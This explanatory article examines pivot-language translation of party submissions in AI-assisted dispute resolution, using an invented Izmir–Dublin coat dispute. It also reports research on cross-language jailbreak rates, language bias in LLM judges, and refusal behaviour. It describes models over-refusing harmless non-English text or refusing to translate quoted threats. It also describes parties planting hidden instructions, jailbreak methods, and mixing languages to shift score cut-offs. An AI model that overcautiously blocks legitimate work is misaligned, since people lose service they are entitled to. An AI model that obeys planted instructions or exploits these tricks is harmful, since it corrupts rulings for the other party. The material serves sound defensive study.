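# Translating multilingual party submissions into one language before an AI model weighs them

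## How a multilingual dispute reaches a model in one language

Mediation services and arbitration bodies have begun to use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to help settle disputes, and researchers are building similar systems for online marketplaces. The two sides of a dispute do not always share a language. One approach is to translate everything they file into a single *pivot language*, usually English, and give the model only the translated text. A *party submission* is a statement or document that one side files for the decision-maker. The *weighing model* is the language model that compares the submissions and then proposes, scores or decides an outcome.

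The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), which revises the rules for settling consumer disputes out of court, names the use of more than one language as a barrier in cross-border cases. It also says that at least two in five online purchases by EU consumers are from traders outside the Union. Under the directive, national contact points must supply machine translations of documents and procedural rules where the parties need them. A dispute body that uses automated means in its decision-making must tell the parties beforehand and let them ask for a review by a person. The preamble exempts "purely administrative or technical tasks" from that duty, and it is debatable whether translating a submission is such a task. These rules do not cover a marketplace's own complaints desk. A report hosted by UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, counts video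 hearings with built-in machine translation among the basic features of online dispute resolution.

### A late delivery

A seller in Izmir who writes only Turkish sells a winter coat through an online marketplace to a buyer in Dublin who writes only English. The listing promised delivery within ten days, but the coat took twenty-four. The buyer wants her money back. The seller replies that he gave the parcel to the carrier on the second day and that, as far as he knows, customs held it. He offers a small discount. The platform asks both for a statement and any evidence, then uses an AI model to weigh the submissions and propose a settlement.

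The case is invented, but its procedure follows real ones. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform where buyer and seller take turns filing text, photographs and videos, and 17 volunteer jurors vote on who wins. Finding the jurors typically takes several days, which is the main reason for wanting a model to do the job. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) describes a product already on sale. Adri, an AI mediator for disputes under about $25,000, interviews each side by chat and summarizes its account. Each side corrects its own summary, the two sides exchange summaries, and Adri makes the first settlement proposal. LawNext's article doesn't mention translation, and *CyberJurors* is about weighing the submissions. The steps below therefore combine this kind of procedure with translation and screening methods that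 other teams have built.

### From two statements to one proposal

The system first has to identify the language of each file. Tools for this are routine. The International Bar Association's *Technology Resources for Arbitration Practitioners* lists plug-ins for document-review software that find foreign-language files, so that lawyers can send them in batches to a human reader or to machine translation. A statement written entirely in Turkish is easy to label, but real messages can mix languages within one text, which is called *code-switching*. For example, a seller may write in Turkish and paste in the carrier's English status line, so a single label for the whole file would be wrong for part of it.

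The Turkish submission then goes to the translator, while the buyer's English passes through untouched. Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, a system for screening prompts in more than 100 languages, write this step as

$$P' = T(P, L_{in} \to L_{std})$$

where $P$ is the original text, $L_{in}$ its language, $L_{std}$ the standard language (English, in their system) and $T$ the translation. Every later part of their system works on $P'$, and their threat model treats the translation engine as a trusted component. Taken together, these choices mean that if $P'$ departs from what the seller wrote, nothing downstream has the means to notice.

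The translator can be a dedicated system that only translates or a general language model prompted to translate. In NLLB, a dedicated system from Meta, the encoder half of the network turns the Turkish sentence into numbers, and the decoder half produces the English sentence from them. A general language model receives the translation request and the seller's text in one input, so any instruction in the seller's text appears alongside the operator's.

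General models and dedicated translation systems also differ in what they will translate. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by Meta researchers on detecting abusive posts through translation, used NLLB alongside three general models and reports that a general model trained for safety may refuse to translate harmful text. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports the same behaviour. Its team sorted the material first and sent whatever looked unsafe to Google's conventional translation service, which typically translates such text. Refusals could matter even in a dispute over a coat. If the carrier's driver threatened the seller when he complained about the delay, and the seller quotes the threat in his statement, a refusal would remove the passage he wants the platform to read.

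The South China Morning Post's *Alibaba's global unit pushes translation-focused AI model* describes a language model that the newspaper's owner, Alibaba, built for translation and intends for marketplaces such as AliExpress, Lazada and Trendyol.

How well any of these works depends partly on the language. A *low-resource language* is one with little text in the data on which developers train models and translators. Huang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism*, attribute language models' weakness in such languages to training data that is dominated by a few languages and varies in quality. Turkish is not low-resource, so the coat dispute is a relatively easy case. In one large public collection of web text, *Translate, then Detect* counts about 428 million documents in German, 89 million in Turkish and 280,000 in Amharic, a language of Ethiopia.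 A seller who wrote in Amharic would be using a language with about one three-hundredth as many documents in that collection as Turkish.

The next step, screening, requires a few more terms. Developers train a language model first on large amounts of raw text, then on example instructions with good answers, and then on people's judgements of its answers. *Safety training* is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its operator's rules. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should have made it refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction placed in material that the model should only read, such as a party's statement.

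A party to a dispute is more likely to try prompt injection than to ask the model for a recipe for explosives. The seller, for example, would gain from a line at the foot of his statement that tells the model to find in his favour. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examines a close parallel, in which researchers hide instructions in their papers, for instance in white type on a white page, in the hope that a model will review them. Like these researchers, a party to a dispute cannot write into the prompt itself (direct injection) and can only place instructions inside a document (indirect injection). Zhu and colleagues planted instructions in 1,441 conference papers and had GPT-5-mini review them. Sweeping commands moved the ratings only a little, but commands aimed at particular parts of the review shifted the ratings and the weaknesses that the model listed.

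A *guard model* is a separate model that screens inputs or actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. A guard model that works only in English needs the translation, but others accept many languages directly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) covers 46 languages, though it also relies heavily on translation when its training examples are made. Its developers generate harmful examples and harmless near-copies in English, translate both into every other language, and keep the English labels. They do not translate the disguises that attackers wrap around a request, because they consider these too specific to English, so the translated examples are all plain requests.

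Length can also be a problem. Sentra-Guard cuts each prompt to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) before classifying it. That is enough for a short chat message, but it would cover perhaps only the first two or three sentences of the seller's statement.

The weighing model then takes the English texts. In the system that Sun and colleagues built, each simulated juror identifies the point in dispute from what the parties wrote, uses the written claims to choose which photographs and videos to inspect, compares the two sides' clues, and gives a verdict. The jurors discuss the case over several rounds and the majority decides. Because the written claims guide the inspection, a mistranslated claim could lead the model to the wrong photograph. The real cases in this study contain 14 images on average, and a text translator does not process them. A seller's screenshot of a Turkish tracking page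 would reach the model in Turkish unless another tool extracts and translates the words.

Finally, the weighing model writes its proposal in English. The buyer reads the English text, and the seller reads a Turkish translation. If the seller rejects the proposal and explains why, the translator puts his reasons into English. Adri allows up to 15 proposals over seven days. In a negotiation that long, the seller's side would go through translation many times, while the buyer's side would never need it.

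The weighing model, which proposes the outcome at the fourth step, therefore reads the buyer's original English but only a translation of the seller's Turkish. The translator, at the second step, is the last part of the system to read the Turkish. A guard model that screened the original as well as the translation would read the seller's own words one step later. The weighing model would still not read them unless the system gave it the original alongside the translation.

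### Canonicalization

Hasan and colleagues call their translation step "normalization", a word from an older part of computer security, where it (or *canonicalization*) means turning many forms of the same content into one standard form before checking or using it.

Software can store the Turkish letter Ç as one code or as a C followed by a separate code for the cedilla, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), part of the standard by which computers store the world's scripts. Both versions look the same to a reader. Suppose a marketplace has banned a shop called Çelik, and its filter compares each new shop name with the banned one, code by code. If the ban list holds the one-code version and the owner registers again with the two-code version, the filter misses it. If the software first converts every name to the standard form, the two versions become identical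 and the filter catches the new registration.

A system has to translate submissions before screening them, just as a program has to convert its input to a standard form before checking it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that check first. Its example is a program that accepts any file path beginning with "/safe_dir/". The path "/safe_dir/../" passes that check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the path leads out of the safe folder. The security foundation OpenSSF gives an example in which a filter that looks for an ordinary slash misses a wider look-alike because the program has not yet normalized the text. Real systems have failed this way. An older security report from the Unicode Consortium describes gatekeeping software that blocked the usual byte for a backslash but let through a longer two-byte form, which a later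 component turned back into a backslash.

For characters, the method works because of two properties. First, the Unicode standard publishes tables of which forms are equivalent, so nobody has to judge whether the two versions of Ç are the same letter. Second, all equivalent forms give the same output, so a simple comparison shows whether two forms are equivalent. Even here, the Unicode Consortium urges caution with its looser rules, which treat a raised 9 as an ordinary 9 and can erase distinctions that matter to the meaning. Whether a translation from Turkish into English has either property is a separate question, and the security argument for translating depends on the answer.

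### Reasons and worries

People propose a pivot language partly for security. Safety training and screening have been weaker outside English, and Hasan and colleagues note that developers design and test most defences only in English. An attack that would fail in English may therefore succeed in another language, and translating it into English first subjects it to the stronger defences.

The other reason to translate is to make the statements easier to compare. Models score the same content differently in different languages. This *language effect* is the change in a model's score or verdict when only the language of the text changes. Translating both statements into English at least lets the model compare them in the same language.

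One worry is that translation loses meaning. The English version may omit the seller's "as far as he knows" and leave a flat assertion about customs, or it may make a courteous refusal sound curt. Adri has a feature that removes hostile wording from a party's offer while the party is drafting it, but a translator can change the tone of a statement without being asked, and a seller who reads no English would not see the change.

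The second worry is unequal treatment, because the decision-maker reads the buyer's statement in the original but the seller's only in translation. A translation mistake might hurt or help the seller, but it can only change his statement.

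## Safety training outside English: how weak it is now

The security argument for a pivot language starts from the claim that models' safety training works less well outside English. Some models still show such a gap, but others now fail more often in English. The claim was easy to defend in 2023. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites two findings from that year: harmful requests in low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, against less than 15% in high-resource languages, and tests with MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages, found about three times the risk in low-resource languages. If those figures still held for every model, a platform that let its weighing model read Amharic directly would lose most of its protection.

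### Why the gap opened

Most safety data is in English or Chinese. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and attributed this gap to several causes, including uneven language coverage in the raw training text and too few judgements from native speakers about which answers are acceptable. Refusal training also transfers poorly to other languages. A model trained on English examples to refuse a request for a weapon may answer the same request in Hausa.

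*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that the three small open models it covers internally represent harmful requests in low-resource languages as harmful, but then fail to refuse them. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) notes that training against toxic or biased language can carry over to other languages while refusal training does not, and lists the reason for this difference as an open question.

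One survey collected nearly 300 papers from computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and discarded the 28% that were not about safety. In 2020, six papers dealt only with English and one dealt with any other language. By 2024, those numbers were 118 and 35. The gap grew from 5 papers to 83, although the share of papers that look beyond English rose from about 14% to 23%. Chinese comes second, with roughly a tenth of the attention English gets. Half of the English-only papers don't name the language studied.

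Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models with published technical reports. Twenty of the models support many languages, but only five of the reports describe safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language. Anthropic ran its abridged single-turn safety tests for Claude Opus 4.1 in English only, according to its *Claude 4 1 System Card*.

Developers who test several languages tend to publish an average. Yong and colleagues revisited an older set of results and added each model's score in its worst language. Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness over the languages tested but scored 18 in Bengali, which is the score a marketplace with Bengali sellers would need.

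### Separating the model from the language and the prompt

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on MultiJail. They argue that the raw percentage of unsafe answers used in earlier work combines several possible causes. The model may have weak safety training or handle the language badly, or the prompt may be mistranslated or hard to refuse in any language.

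MultiJail has 315 prompts, each in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly the smaller or faster versions, at up to four levels of output randomness. Each of the resulting 61 configurations answered every prompt ten times in each language, for about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses as safe or unsafe, and two people who checked 300 of them agreed with it 93% and 97% of the time.

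The statistical model comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For model $j$, prompt $i$ and language $L$, the margin $m$ by which safety exceeds difficulty is

$$m = \theta_j + \delta_{jL} - \beta_i - \gamma_L - \tau_{iL}$$

and the probability of a safe answer is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i m}}$$

The second formula turns the margin, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. In the margin, $\theta_j$ is the model's general safety and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safety it gains or loses in language $L$. The prompt's difficulty in English is $\beta_i$, the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt is $\gamma_L$, and any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language is $\tau_{iL}$. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.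 In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero.

Suppose, for example, that $\alpha$ is 1 and a model's safety exceeds a prompt's difficulty by 2 in English, so that it answers safely 88% of the time. If Swahili makes every prompt harder by 0.5 and this one harder by another 1, the margin shrinks to 0.5 and the safe rate falls to 62%. The rate would also be 62% if the model were 1.5 points less safe in Swahili, but then its developer would have to retrain it, whereas in the first case somebody should look at the prompt. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues fixed the scale with 40 prompts that behave much the same in every language, and assumed that most values of $\tau$ lie near zero.

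The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across the 61 configurations. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the 2023 results would suggest. But 22 configurations gave unsafe answers most often in English: all 16 from xAI's Grok family, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. In the Grok versions that do not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

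The 22 of 61 configurations that did worst in English are weaker evidence than they seem, because some share an underlying model. When Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, six of 16 did worst in English, and most of those were Grok. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so its order of languages makes little practical difference. The reversal also appeared on a second benchmark, XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. That group had eight fewer Grok configurations and included eight from the GPT family, so the effect is not limited to Grok.

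A model can appear safe in a language because it does not understand it. This had little effect on Grok's results in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found incomprehension in 2.2% of its answers, and correcting for it changed the rates by less than a point. Incomprehension does explain the apparent safety of some other models. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the open model Aya 101 appeared much safer in Yoruba than in English because it understood very little Yoruba. In the same tests, GPT-4o mini's failure rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about the same in both.

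Nobody has explained the reversal. The MultiJail prompts were written in English and then translated, so they may simply work better in English. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely because the XSafety prompts were translated by a different method. But those prompts are still translations, so the XSafety result weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The low-resource languages did worse in some respects. After allowing for the general effect of each language, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages, refusing a prompt on one run and complying on the next, so a platform that tests each prompt only once could easily overestimate a model's safety.

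Native speakers rated 945 of the translated prompts and found notable problems in 11%. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but some of the most extreme values came from obvious errors, such as the translation of "illegal drugs" as "medicine" in a Bengali prompt.

### Turkish, with and without an attack

MultiJail's ten languages do not include Turkish. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) covers Turkish, English and eight other languages. The study tested six models on harmful requests, first stated plainly and then with two published jailbreak methods, here called A and B. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to one set of 200 requests.

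| Model | Plain, English | Plain, Turkish | A, English | A, Turkish | B, English | B, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 6.0 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 26.5 | 80.0 | 58.0 | 99.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 12.5 | 59.5 | 53.0 | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 46.5 | 74.0 | 63.0 | 94.5 | 90.5 |
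| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 28.0 | 66.5 | 59.5 | 47.5 | 92.0 |

On plain requests, the two commercial models are almost equally safe in English and Turkish, while the four open models are much less safe in Turkish. But five of the six models are safer in Turkish than in English against attack method A, and four are safer against attack method B. Across all ten languages, English is the safest for plain requests and the least safe against A, while Telugu is the third least safe for plain requests and the safest against both attack methods.

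Atil and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand a trick to fall for it, and that models understand English best. Telugu's good results may also partly reflect models' confusion in that language, because the unsafe rates do not count nonsensical answers as failures.

Claude Sonnet 4 is the main exception. Against B, it gave no unsafe answers in English, but 44% of its answers in Turkish were unsafe. A platform that runs this model therefore has good reason to prefer English, while a platform that runs either Qwen model has much less reason to, because B succeeds nearly every time in both languages.

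Defences varied just as much. In one, the model checks its own answer for harm, which cut GPT-4o's unsafe answers under A by 67% in English and 69% in Turkish. With Qwen2.5 7B and plain requests, the same check more than doubled unsafe answers in English but cut them by 13% in Turkish and 82% in Swahili. The case for English as a pivot language assumes that defences work better in English, but with Qwen2.5 7B this one worked worse in English than in Turkish or Swahili.

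### Newer models

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that single harmful requests translated into four African languages mostly no longer worked on commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it used only 47 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise that relied on human annotators. The exercise found that safeguards in other languages tend to be slightly weaker than in English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest.

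*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, scoring a refusal as 1 and full compliance as 0. Adding the other three languages to English lowered the average score for seven models, raised it for three and left four unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. Since a quarter of the full sample is English, its average in the other three languages was about 0.49. All three are well-resourced languages. *LSR* (2026) tested the same model in four West African languages and found that its refusal rate fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55%, though the test had only 14 prompts.

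GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the newest models in these tests, scored a perfect 1.00 in *AIR-BENCH Live* because a moderation filter at the provider blocked every prompt before it reached them. The filter worked in all four languages, but the scores don't measure the models' own safety training.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly older flagship models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in English and Korean on 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. Native speakers did the translation. The models tended to produce less harmful material in Korean. Without the jailbreak wording, the closed models were still a little safer in Korean than in English, but the open models were less safe in Korean. Atil and colleagues had found a similar pattern for Turkish a few months earlier.

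Safety training in small open models is still weaker outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) covers two of these models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One refused 94% of harmful requests in English and 74% in Turkish. A marketplace that runs such a model to save money can't rely on the reassuring results for GPT-5.2.

### Refusals and rulings

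Nearly all of these tests count refusals, but the seller in Izmir wants a ruling in his favour, which is an ordinary output that models are not trained to withhold. A refusal failure is an answer the model should not have given to anybody, whereas a biased ruling is one it was allowed to give but reached for a bad reason, such as the language of a statement or an instruction planted in it. A model could refuse every harmful request in Turkish and still undervalue a Turkish statement, or do badly on MultiJail and still judge a dispute over coats fairly.

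*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that existing multilingual benchmarks judge safety by whether a model refuses. They do not detect when a model agrees too readily with what a user has told it. In a dispute, where each side supplies its own version of events, that weakness would matter more than a failure to refuse.

The refusal results are still indirect evidence. Lemofouet and colleagues cite earlier work in which models followed instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources. A model that weighs submissions must also follow instructions, starting with the rule that a party's statement is evidence and not an order. In XSafety, Zhang and colleagues found some of the largest prompt-specific language gaps in goal hijacking, where a prompt is written to pull the model away from its assigned task. Of the results here, this is the closest to what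 a dishonest party would attempt.

Excessive refusals could also hurt an honest party. The second small model in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation* responded fairly consistently to harmful requests across languages, but it refused 6.4% of harmless ones in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other eleven languages. Such a model might refuse a Turkish statement in which the seller quotes the driver's threat but accept the same passage in English.

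## How a model's verdict shifts with the language it reads

The fairness argument for translating submissions into a pivot language is that a model's verdict can shift with the language it reads, which can favor one party regardless of what either argues. How useful translation is depends on the size of this effect and on whether something simpler would remove it.

### The same answers in 23 languages

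In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight evaluators score the same questions and answers in 23 languages, including English and Turkish. Four were language models prompted to mark answers from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which give answers a numerical score that developers use to steer the training of other models. The questions and answers came from a public benchmark with four parts, covering ordinary chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety. Professional translators produced the non-English versions. The benchmark has a better and a worse answer to each question, and the evaluators scored the worse one because marks for good answers tend to bunch at the top of the scale.

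The four prompted judges gave the same content average marks ranging from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. The differences between languages were statistically significant for all eight evaluators. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic usually scored near the top, and Italian, French, Spanish and English near the bottom. The reward models gave English the lowest average mark.

The coat dispute involves Turkish and English, so this table shows each judge's average marks in those languages across the four parts of the benchmark, with Hindi for comparison.

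| Judge | English | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 3.84 | 3.99 | 4.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.97 | 3.33 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.28 | 3.58 | 3.77 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 2.92 | 2.73 | 3.18 |

Three of the four models score Turkish higher than English, by between 0.15 and 0.36 points. M-Prometheus, the only one whose developers trained it to evaluate in many languages, scores Turkish nearly 0.2 points lower. The seller would therefore gain from writing in Turkish under three of these models and lose under the fourth. The models also differ in general strictness, by almost a full point in English, but this distorts a comparison less because a stricter model scores both parties lower.

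Models tend to give higher scores to text in lower-resource languages, which is surprising because they generally perform worse in languages with less training data. Zhou and colleagues compared each language's scores with its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. For the reward models, the rank correlation was −0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that languages with less web text tended to score higher. The link was weaker for the prompted judges. "Lower-resource" is relative here. Hindi, which got the most generous marks from the prompted judges, is classed as high-resource in the benchmark. All 23 languages are classed as high- or medium-resource, so the results do not cover a seller who writes in a low-resource language such as Amharic.

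Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern on the two parts of the benchmark that they scored. The spread between languages was about 0.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.7 to 1.3 points for Qwen3-32B. Both models are small compared with the flagship models of 2026, though Zhou and colleagues present them as frontier models.

Every non-English text in this benchmark is a translation from English, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of Turkish from the effect of translation. In the coat dispute, the seller's statement was written in Turkish and then translated into English. If models are more generous partly because a text is translated, they could still be somewhat more generous to the seller's statement in English.

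### Where the extra points come from

Zhou and colleagues break down the score of answer $x_i$ in language $\ell$ as

$$\text{score}_{i,\ell} = f(x_i) + \beta\,\text{NLL}_{i,\ell} + b(\ell) + \varepsilon_{i,\ell}$$

The first term, $f(x_i)$, is the score the content would receive if language played no role. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable the text is under the model. The model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and NLL is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. $\beta$ is the number of points each unit of NLL adds to the score. The baseline $b(\ell)$ is a fixed bonus or penalty for the language, and $\varepsilon$ is noise.

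The comparison uses total surprise, summed over all the tokens in an answer, because models split unfamiliar languages into more tokens and a per-token average hides the difference. For one reward model, the average Hebrew answer had a total surprise of 9,441 and its English counterpart 3,603, although their per-token averages were almost identical.

The second term rests on the hypothesis that a model applies a looser standard for good writing in a language it handles less well, and so marks more leniently. The evidence partly supports this, since languages that were more surprising to the reward models on average got higher scores. But surprise does not account for the whole effect. When Zhou and colleagues added language to a model that predicted scores from surprise alone, the fit improved significantly in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and benchmark part. Within a single language,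 more surprising answers did not reliably score higher, and in the two chat parts they more often scored lower. Much of the bonus appears to come from the language as a whole, so the seller probably could not remove it by writing simpler Turkish.

### Why a ranking test misses the effect

Developers usually validate an evaluator by giving it two answers to the same question and checking that the better one gets the higher score. Both answers are in the same language. When the evaluator's score for answer B is subtracted from its score for answer A, the baseline cancels:

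$$\text{score}_{A,\ell} - \text{score}_{B,\ell} = f(x_A) - f(x_B) + \beta(\text{NLL}_{A,\ell} - \text{NLL}_{B,\ell}) + \text{noise}$$

A model could add two points to everything written in Hindi and still pass this test perfectly. In a dispute, however, A may be in English and B in Turkish. Leaving out surprise and noise, the difference becomes

$$\text{score}_{A,\text{en}} - \text{score}_{B,\text{tr}} \approx f(x_A) - f(x_B) + b(\text{en}) - b(\text{tr})$$

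and the two baselines no longer cancel. With the Qwen judge in the table, a Turkish statement exactly as good as the buyer's English one would lead by about 0.36 points. Translating it into English replaces $b(\text{tr})$ with $b(\text{en})$, and the baselines cancel again. This is the comparability argument in its most exact form. It assumes that the weighing model scores each statement separately. A model that reads both statements together and names a winner may not work this way, and the formula makes no prediction about it.

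Language also affects results when a system applies one cut-off to every language. A marketplace might automatically refund any buyer whose claim the model scores above a set number. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off for each reward model at its median score and compared how many answers passed in each language. The gap in pass rates between the most and least favoured languages averaged 33 percentage points over the four parts of the benchmark, and 43 points in harder chat. On the safety questions, one reward model passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, though it ranked pairs correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

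One of those safety questions asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenges the premise, while the worse one accepts it. The same reward model ranked the two answers correctly in both languages, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. As a result, a single cut-off blocked the English version and let the Ukrainian one through.

The abstract of *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* reports that the evaluators ranked with more than 90% accuracy, but that figure describes the better cases. Each evaluator's average over the chat and safety parts was between about 80% and 91%, and one reward model scored only 56% on Hebrew chat. The argument still holds where ranking is excellent, because pass rates differed by up to 34 points even among languages with accuracy above 95%.

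### Adjusting the scores instead of translating

If each language mostly adds a fixed amount to the score, a platform could measure that amount and subtract it instead of translating submissions. Zhou and colleagues tested this by calculating how far each language's average score was from the overall average and subtracting that difference from every score in that language. This has the same effect as setting a separate cut-off for each language. On average, the gap in pass rates fell from 33.4 points to 11.6. They report a 60.9% reduction, which is the average of the reductions in the individual runs.

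The remaining gap has at least two causes. Scores spread most widely in English and least widely in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, and moving a cut-off up or down cannot make distributions of different widths match. The effect of language also varies from answer to answer. After the correction, this interaction between language and answer accounted for 18.8% of the remaining variation in scores. A correction that is right for Turkish statements on average could therefore be wrong for the seller's statement.

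The adjustment also depends on the kind of text. The Llama judge's Turkish marks were 0.71 points above its English ones in harder chat but 0.11 above in reasoning. A marketplace would have to measure the offset on dispute statements in every language its users write, and again whenever it changed models.

Separate cut-offs also require the system to identify the language of each text, and code-switching can make that identification fail. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in an English frame, and a common language-detection tool labelled 44% of the mixed texts as English. The reward model in this test scored English lower than Hindi, so its English cut-off was lower too. Each cut-off would have passed half of the pure texts in its language, but 75% of the mixed texts passed the English cut-off. The experiment used only one reward model and one pair of languages. Still, a party could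 produce the same mixture on purpose or by accident, as the seller would if he pasted the carrier's English status lines into his Turkish statement.

### How often verdicts agree across languages

An average score can hide changes in individual verdicts. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) measured how often a model reached the same verdict on the same content in different languages. They tested five models on five tasks, including question answering and summarization, and used 25 languages in total. The instructions stayed in English, and only the material being judged changed language.

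Their measure, Fleiss' kappa, comes from studies in which several people classify the same items. Fu and Liu treated one model reading one language as one rater, so that GPT-4o reading German and GPT-4o reading Thai counted as two. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average share of pairs of raters that agree on an item and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share that would agree by chance, given how common each verdict is. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

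Fu and Liu report an average agreement between languages of about 0.3, but the fifty values in their main table average closer to 0.2. Agreement was higher on yes-or-no verdicts than on marks from 1 to 5. Verdicts in European languages matched the English ones more often than verdicts in low-resource languages did. Neither a larger model nor extra multilingual training reliably improved agreement.

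A kappa of 0.3 is possible even when most verdicts stay the same across languages. Fu and Liu gave the judges only correct reference answers, so a good judge should accept nearly all of them. When one verdict is that common, chance agreement is very high, and even a few disagreements can make kappa low. On one question-answering task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14. Chance alone would make two languages agree about 95% of the time, and a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to actual agreement of about 96%. GPT-4o had the best kappa in the study, 0.54, on summaries, but it accepted 66% of them, so its actual agreement was only about 79%. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found the same distortion in their data and warn that a low kappa on reference answers can come with substantial actual agreement.

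*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, largely avoids this problem. It paired each of 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one, so a good judge should accept half the answers. It tested GPT-6.1, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and Jev, a cheap model that gives only the probability of each possible verdict.

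| Model | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 |

These figures can't be compared directly with the 2025 ones because the task and the mix of answers differ. They do show that a strong recent model can give almost the same verdicts in 23 languages when the question has a definite answer. Qwen's verdict changed for about one answer in seven.

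The two weaker models also erred in opposite directions. In low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts were wrong where its English verdicts had been right, mostly because it accepted wrong answers that it had rejected in English. Qwen more often rejected correct answers that it had accepted in English. On one question in Welsh, Jev accepted a wrong answer and Qwen rejected the right one, though both had judged the two answers correctly in English. Jev's errors fit the leniency that Zhou and colleagues measured, but Qwen's do not. GPT-6.1 costs 31 to 61 times as much to run as Jev, so Jev would appeal to a marketplace with thousands of small claims, but its verdicts would change more with language than GPT-6.1's.

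Models are much weaker on matters of judgement, such as whether a seller who posted a parcel on the second day should pay for a customs delay, than on exam answers, which are either right or wrong. Liu and colleagues had the three models rate the quality of chatbot responses from 1 to 5, and the correlation with human ratings was only about 0.3. They did not measure whether the models' ratings stayed the same across languages.

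When shown two responses in both orders, Qwen chose the same one only 76.6% of the time, compared with 94.6% for GPT-6.1. Translating both parties' statements into English would not fix this sensitivity to order, so a platform would have to address it separately.

### The language of the instructions

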